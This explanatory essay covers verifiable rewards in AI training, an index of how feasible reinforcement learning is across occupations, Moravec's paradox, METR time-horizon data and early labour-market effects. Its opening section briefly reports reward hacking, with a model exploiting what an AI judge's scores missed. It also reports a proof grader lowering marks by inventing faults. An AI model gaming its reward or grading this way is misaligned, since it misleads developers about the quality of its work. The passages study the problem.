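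Writing can't be graded like a multiple-choice test. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one system that compares pairs of stories using a list of writing principles and another that generates new criteria for each instruction. It also cites research in which training on a mix of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone.

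Training can still exploit whatever a judge's scores don't capture, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model trained on scores from a language-model judge drifted away from human writers in sentence length and in its use of paragraphs and semicolons. The researchers added simple programs that measured these features and rewarded more human-like values. The writing moved back towards the human pattern while the judge's scores stayed the same, so the scores evidently did not depend on these differences.

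Programs like these catch only faults that someone has already noticed and can count. They would miss a memo that mentions every point on the rubric but argues none of them well. To catch such memos, experts need to read some of the highest-scoring attempts during training and revise the rubric, which brings back part of the human work the rubric was meant to save.

### Proofs in ordinary language

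Mathematical proofs are a useful test case because they are hard to grade automatically, but experts usually agree on whether one is correct. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model working in ordinary language had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver level with systems that relied on formal languages, and people had to translate the problems for them.

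OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning, not to a method built for the Olympiad. The result is good evidence that models can learn this kind of work. But without a published account of the training, outsiders can't tell whether the skill carried over from problems with checkable answers or came from practice with a model that graded proofs.

DeepSeek described the second route openly in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained one model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and used the grades to reward a model that wrote proofs. The grader could lower a mark by inventing a fault, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the reported faults were real. The company claimed gold-level performance on the same Olympiad problems.

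Legal memos would be harder to grade. Two competent lawyers may disagree about how cautious the advice should be, and the outcome of the case may not show who was right. A developer could train a grader to match one firm's preferences, but another firm might not want a model trained with it.

### Amodei's doubt and the case against him

In the interview with Patel, Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed part of the remaining doubt to disruptions such as a war over Taiwan. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that there was a reliable path to these, because Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from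 verifiable tasks to others. He gave no measurements of this generalization, and his company sells the models.

Patel replied that people become good at many things without verifiable rewards, so the emphasis on verification suggests a lack of confidence in how well models generalise. He also raised a stronger objection, paraphrasing the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system that learned the way people do would not need billions of dollars of data and custom environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. If models do need them, they lack something basic that more environments won't supply.

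Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people do and called this a puzzle, but he guessed it would not matter. People start life with abilities that evolution gave them, while a model starts from random weights, so he places its training between evolution and a human lifetime of learning. Once trained, he said, models learn very well from the material they are given. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build environments for particular programs such as Slack, and Amodei gave his answer about breadth and GPT-2.

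Sutton's side would predict the small gains in Xi and colleagues' experiment, but each model in that experiment had practised in only one environment. Amodei's argument is about models that practise in a great many, so a fair test would compare how well large models trained on different numbers of environments do work that none of them had practised.

Whether skills carry over matters even for software, because no test suite can grade the design documents engineers write. Patel argued that if models can do only verifiable tasks, they may not be able to automate software engineering, because engineers also write memos about what to build. Amodei replied that a grand vision is the company's job, not the engineer's, but he accepted that engineers do write design documents.

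## Which occupations does this put first, and do the data agree?

If practice in one kind of work helps little with another, AI should first learn the jobs whose tasks are easy to run and score. The RL Feasibility Index, published in May 2026, estimates which jobs those are. It covers 894 occupations and 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work.

### How the index scores an occupation

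The researchers gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one task at a time, along with the occupation it belongs to. The model first classified each task by whether a person could do it mainly by digital means. Tasks that need physical work, 40.7% of the total, automatically scored zero because the environments the researchers have in mind exist in software.

The model then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

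| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 4.5 |
| Simulability | The setting is digital and costs almost nothing to copy | 5.4 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is available in digital form | 5.5 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 4.4 |
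| Feedback | The model learns at once how well each step went | 4.6 |
| Tool access | The work needs only text, code or commands | 6.1 |
| Output | The work leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.4 |

All eight count equally, and the index converts their average to a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{task score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average of the eight scores} - 1}{9}$$

Digital tasks scored 45.5 on average. The same task can score differently across occupations. For a statistical assistant, preparing a report means formatting tables of numbers, which is easy to check, while for a chief sustainability officer it means weighing qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties.

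An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by O\*NET's importance ratings. If an occupation has a digital task that scores 60, with an importance of 4, and a physical task that scores 0, with an importance of 2, its score is (4 × 60 + 2 × 0)/6 = 40. The highest occupation score was 71, and the mean was 26.9.

The researchers later repeated the scoring with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In this version, data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score very high. Firefighters and occupational therapy aides score below 5, and 47 occupations score zero.

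### Feasibility and exposure

Most earlier indexes measure *exposure*, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues, who published one of the best-known indexes in *Science* in 2024, asked human annotators and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

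Exposure and feasibility can differ because a model may be useful for work it could not practise. A chatbot can help a chief executive draft a speech, but a developer cannot have a model run the same company 64 times from the same starting point.

Across all tasks, the two measures still have a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Much of this comes from physical work, which scores low on both. When the researchers kept only the digital tasks, the correlation fell to 0.15. In the later version it fell less, from 0.91 to 0.38. But when they replaced GPT-4's exposure ratings with those of human annotators, the correlation among digital tasks was −0.10. Some of the remaining agreement may therefore arise because language models produced both sets of scores. GPT-4's ratings can differ a lot from people's. It rated the exposure of medical transcriptionists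 at 0.87, while people rated it at 0.23.

Exposure and feasibility diverge for plant operators and microbiologists. A gas plant operator reads instruments, adjusts controls and soon sees the effect on the instruments. The job involves little text for a chatbot to help with, so exposure is low, but the readings could supply a reward. A microbiologist reads papers and writes reports, which a chatbot can speed up, but the experiments behind the reports are slow and hard to simulate. The occupation therefore scores high on exposure and low on feasibility.

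The operator's high score assumes that someone can simulate the plant well enough, and a short task description doesn't show whether such a simulator exists.

Few workers are in occupations on which the measures disagree. The researchers split the occupations at the median of each measure and counted 93.7 million job records from October 2022:

| Exposure | RL feasibility | Share of jobs | Mean salary |
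|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 75.2% | $99,348 |
| Low | Low | 16.1% | $61,610 |
| High | Low | 5.4% | $122,970 |
| Low | High | 3.3% | $75,798 |

The last row contains the plant operators and railroad conductors that exposure measures might overlook, but its membership is unstable. When the researchers dropped the physical tasks and recalculated the medians, only 17 of the 150 occupations in this group had been there before.

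### Equal weights and machine-made scores

Suppose a task scores 1 on verification, because nobody can verify whether it went well, and 10 on the other seven dimensions. Its average is 71/8 = 8.875, which rescales to 87.5 out of 100, even though a model could attempt it millions of times without ever receiving a useful reward. A task that scores 7 on all eight dimensions is far better suited to training but gets only 66.7.

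The researchers justify equal weights partly by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no better for training than one that can be simulated but not verified. But training fails in both cases, which is a reason to treat both conditions as necessary. The researchers call simulability a prerequisite, yet a task that scores 1 on it can also reach 87.5 overall.

A stricter index, in *The atomic structure of work* (2026), combines a rating of what AI can technically do with a rating of business risk, and rules out automation when the risk is high, however capable the AI is. If the RL Feasibility Index used the lowest of the eight scores instead of the average, the unverifiable task would drop from 87.5 to zero, and the task with eight equal scores would stay at 66.7.

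Such lopsided tasks are probably rare. Scores on seven of the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and a single common factor accounts for 65% of the variation in all eight. Changing the weights might therefore move few occupations very far. But the model scored all eight dimensions of a task in one answer, so an overall judgment of the task may have influenced every score.

The scores also include a forecast, because the model was instructed to count training methods that might plausibly exist within five years, including better AI graders. A task can therefore score well based on a predicted grader that nobody has built.

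In the later version, the researchers also had GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 score the same tasks. The three models' occupation scores correlated with one another at about 0.97, so the ranking hardly depends on which of them is used. The models could still make the same mistakes, because they were trained on much of the same text. The researchers checked their scoring rubric against confirmed cases of deployment, but they leave a comparison with human experts' scores to future work.

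The original link between higher pay and higher scores did not hold after the change of model. In the first version, an occupation that paid twice as much as another of similar seniority scored about 9 points higher. In the later version, it scored about 1 point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People in the middle of their careers score highest in both versions.

The index also ranks clerical work above computing, though AI advanced in computing first. This doesn't refute the index, which is meant to show where training is feasible rather than when it will happen. The researchers say the timing depends on costs and wages, and software is an extreme case because its wage bill can pay for a great deal of training.

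### Moravec's paradox

An older theory predicts the order of automation from human biology. In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. AI researchers now use *Moravec's paradox* to mean the general claim that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa.

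*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives an evolutionary explanation. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of every connection, only the brain's general design and how it learns. Evolution improved that design, and each person's experience sets the connection strengths.

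Erdil estimates that a human brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use more computation than this in training, and far more data. He infers that the brain must have better algorithms wherever people still outperform AI. Evolution had enough time and selection pressure to produce these algorithms only for skills that are both old and important for survival, such as seeing and moving, and not for abstract reasoning, which is too recent.

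This suggests a way to predict which tasks AI will learn early. If evolution has perfected a skill, nearly everyone should be good at it. A large gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, would suggest that evolution has done little to improve the skill and that AI can catch up soon. A commenter objected that Olympic gymnasts are vastly better than other people at movement, which is an ancient skill. Another replied that gymnastics isn't ancient, and that people differ only modestly at walking and running, which are. An ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, about 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take, but would lose to a chess champion even with 4.5 times as long to think.

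The exchange shows that the test's result depends on how broadly someone defines a skill, so anyone who already knows what AI does poorly can choose a definition that fits that knowledge.

Erdil expects AI to take over the abstract parts of research early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of high-level management. He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer. His list overlaps with the RL Feasibility Index, but not everywhere:

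| Work | RL Feasibility Index | Erdil's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | High, but below clerical work | Early |
| Data entry and payroll | Very high | Not on his list |
| Top management | Low | Early in part, though people may keep the roles |
| Composing music | Low for musicians | Early |
| Plumbing and car repair | Low | Late |

We can't use mathematics and software to decide between the theories, since both fields are abstract and have answers that a program can check. Management and art could provide a test, because people differ greatly in ability in these fields but a developer has no reliable grader.

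Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses Erdil's argument to score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four equally weighted factors: how much people differ in performance, how much training data exists, how little the task relies on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and how small the brain's algorithmic advantage is. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, while riggers and power-line installers ranked near the bottom.

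The ranking agrees with Erdil's list, but this is weak support for his theory. The models' training data may have included the theory's predictions, and the instructions used debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data. One of the three models rated only about 60% of the tasks and gave suspiciously high scores to almost every job with "technician" in its name. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal takes this as a sign that the method is robust, but it doesn't show that either index predicts automation.

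Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects the paradox itself in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers rarely discuss either kind. Suppose 25 tasks were easy for both, 25 were hard for both, 25 were easy only for people, and 25 were easy only for AI. Difficulty for people would then be unrelated to difficulty for AI. But if researchers ignored the first 50 tasks, the other 50 would show a perfect negative relationship.

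He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may depend on much older abilities and so be impossible to build without them. Early reasoning programs worked in closed domains with fixed rules and failed elsewhere. Until performance jumped around 2012, computer vision was a standard example of a skill that is hard for AI.

Narayanan suggests that AI reasoning may instead be limited by a lack of verifiers. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but no system can get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. The RL Feasibility Index rests on similar reasoning, although Narayanan offers the idea as a possibility and distrusts predictions of AI progress in general.

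People who avoid theory usually extrapolate from current AI, and Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that such forecasts have a poor record. In a 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well wherever a programmer could specify the procedure and measure success. Deep learning then produced systems that perform tasks without anyone specifying a procedure. Being able to measure success still matters, but now because it makes reinforcement learning easier. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models, but Erdil expects such jobs to be more exposed to AI in the long run.

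His warning also applies to the RL Feasibility Index, which ranks jobs by how well they fit today's main training method. If developers find a method that needs less practice or no grader, the index could become outdated as quickly as the earlier ones.

### Progress by domain

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers a rough test, because it covers work that the theories treat differently. METR applied its time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, to nine existing benchmarks. The estimates describe the best models of early 2025:

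| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Models were far behind at operating ordinary programs, even though this work happens entirely on a computer. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two benchmarks METR used for this work, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. This fits Moravec's paradox, since pointing is an evolutionarily old skill that people find trivial. It also suggests that the RL Feasibility Index gives too little weight to tool access. A task that requires clicking through an awkward program loses at most 12.5 points out of 100 for tool access, but in early 2025 such interfaces were associated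 with time horizons dozens of times shorter. Clerks do much of their work in programs like these, which may help explain why the index ranks them higher than their place in the order so far.

Poor clicking can't explain the whole gap, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure. Labs had built fewer environments for office software than for code, so models had less practice with it. If that was the main cause, training on the many website copies that developers have since bought should close some of the gap. METR found that computer use was improving about as fast as software work and was roughly two years behind. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at one doubling every four months.

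METR (2026), a January note by one of the researchers behind the method, repeats the estimate of 40–100 times. If that ratio still held for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, its horizon for computer use would be at least about 10 to 24 minutes. The same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

Video is harder to reconcile with the paradox. Understanding a moving scene is an ancient skill, yet models correctly answered more than half of the questions about hour-long videos. METR considers the time horizon a poor measure for video because longer videos were not much harder for models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

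These comparisons favour work that is easy to grade, because benchmark designers choose tasks they can run and score easily, and developers can train models on similar tasks. METR notes that its data barely cover the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The benchmarks therefore can't settle the disagreement between Erdil and the RL Feasibility Index over management.

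An informal test in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) comes closer to ungraded work. A staff member gave AI agents three of his own tasks. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but many of its results were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed a complete rewrite after about 40 comments. Two agents tried to copy a finished article into a publishing system. One struggled to copy the text at all, and the other invented the footnotes.

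He gave AI a 50% chance of completing the web interface by late 2027, the publishing task by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He found writing the article easier than the coding, but expected AI to take longer to learn it because good writing is hard to measure and laboratories have more to gain from code. He counted about 1.7 million US software jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives a total for software roughly nine times that for writing.

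The expected delay for writing agrees with the RL Feasibility Index and is evidence against Erdil's early date for automating art that requires no physical skill. But this delay is one person's forecast about one kind of article, and newer models have appeared since.

### From ability to adoption

People seem to use AI in the occupations that exposure measures predict. Schaal cites a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which usage by occupation correlated at more than 0.7 with the exposure measure of Eloundou and colleagues. But usage includes asking for help with an email, so it is a poor guide to which jobs AI can do without a person.

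High scores on realistic tests don't settle that either. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work tasks that professionals designed, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it. But in February 2026, the economic effects were still small. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon of eight hours is closer to a day's work by a new hire or outside contractor, who doesn't know the firm's history and habits, than to a day's work by an experienced employee.

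Reliability also matters more in paid work than on a benchmark. METR argues in its January note that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes, nobody can easily check the AI's version, and each mistake takes five hours to repair. At a 95% success rate, repairs take an average of 15 minutes per task, which is longer than the person would need to do it. At 98%, they take 6 minutes, so automation saves time.

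Estimates of AI's economic effect depend heavily on this step from ability to adoption. Erdil reconstructs a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In it, about 20% of US work by wages is exposed to language models, and firms would profit from automating 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. If automation raises productivity on that work by about 17.6%, the whole economy gains about 0.8% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's own 0.7%.

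Erdil objects that this describes slightly better language models, not the new abilities that AI will probably gain in a decade. The 23% is also doubtful. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision and applies only if every firm builds its own system. If the whole economy shares one system, their figure is 88%, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 3.1%.

### Job openings and young workers

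The RL Feasibility Index study tracked job openings in 867 occupations over 51 months, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2.9% fall in openings relative to other occupations in the same broad group. This result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-value was 0.085, which means a difference at least this large would appear about one time in twelve if the index had no relation to openings.

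The date that divides the two periods is a bigger problem than the p-value, because the first of the current reasoning models appeared almost two years after it. Any effect in 2023 must therefore have come from earlier chatbots or from something other than AI. Feasibility and exposure are also so closely correlated that the result can't show which of them mattered unless the analysis includes both.

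Evidence on young workers is stronger, but it is about exposure to AI. Schaal cites a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment of early-career workers had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations, relative to others. The decline was larger where AI tends to replace work than where it tends to assist workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced workers have tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and find hard to write down. A graduate's knowledge comes mostly from books and courses, which AI has also learned from. Schaal reports a second study with a similar pattern, in which firms that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior staff by 22% from 2023.

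The cause remains in dispute because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies reduced hiring after expanding quickly during the pandemic. Both would hurt young applicants in software, one of the most exposed occupations. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't controls for changes that affected all of them equally, but the adopters may have been the same technology firms that had hired too many people.

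If tacit knowledge is the cause, it would also limit reinforcement learning, because people can't write a grader for a standard they can't put into words. Young workers would then be losing the tasks that are easiest to specify, while older colleagues keep the rest. Testing this would require data on which tasks employers stopped giving to junior workers, which employment totals don't show.

Employers can also act before or after AI is able to do the work. A manager who expects AI to improve may stop hiring juniors now, while another may ignore a system that already works. Narayanan notes that factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years before the cars became a common political issue.
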